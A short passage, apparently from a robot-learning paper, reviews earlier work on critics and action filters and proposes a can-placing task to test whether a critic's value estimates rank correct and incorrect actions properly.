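Earlier experiments contain parts of this test. Nair and colleagues reset their simulator to demonstrated states, but they did so to help the arm learn. Bøhn and colleagues measured how many actions their filter accepted, as did Grigsby and Qi, but neither group checked which decisions were right. Teegavarapu and colleagues judged human corrections with a separate critic, whose scores are also estimates.

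Can-Paired would be a good place to start because, once the arm holds the can, placing it in the bin succeeds and tossing it away fails. If a critic ranked these actions correctly but the learner still tossed the can, the fault would lie in how the learner turns values into actions. If the critic ranked them wrongly, the value estimates would have to improve first.
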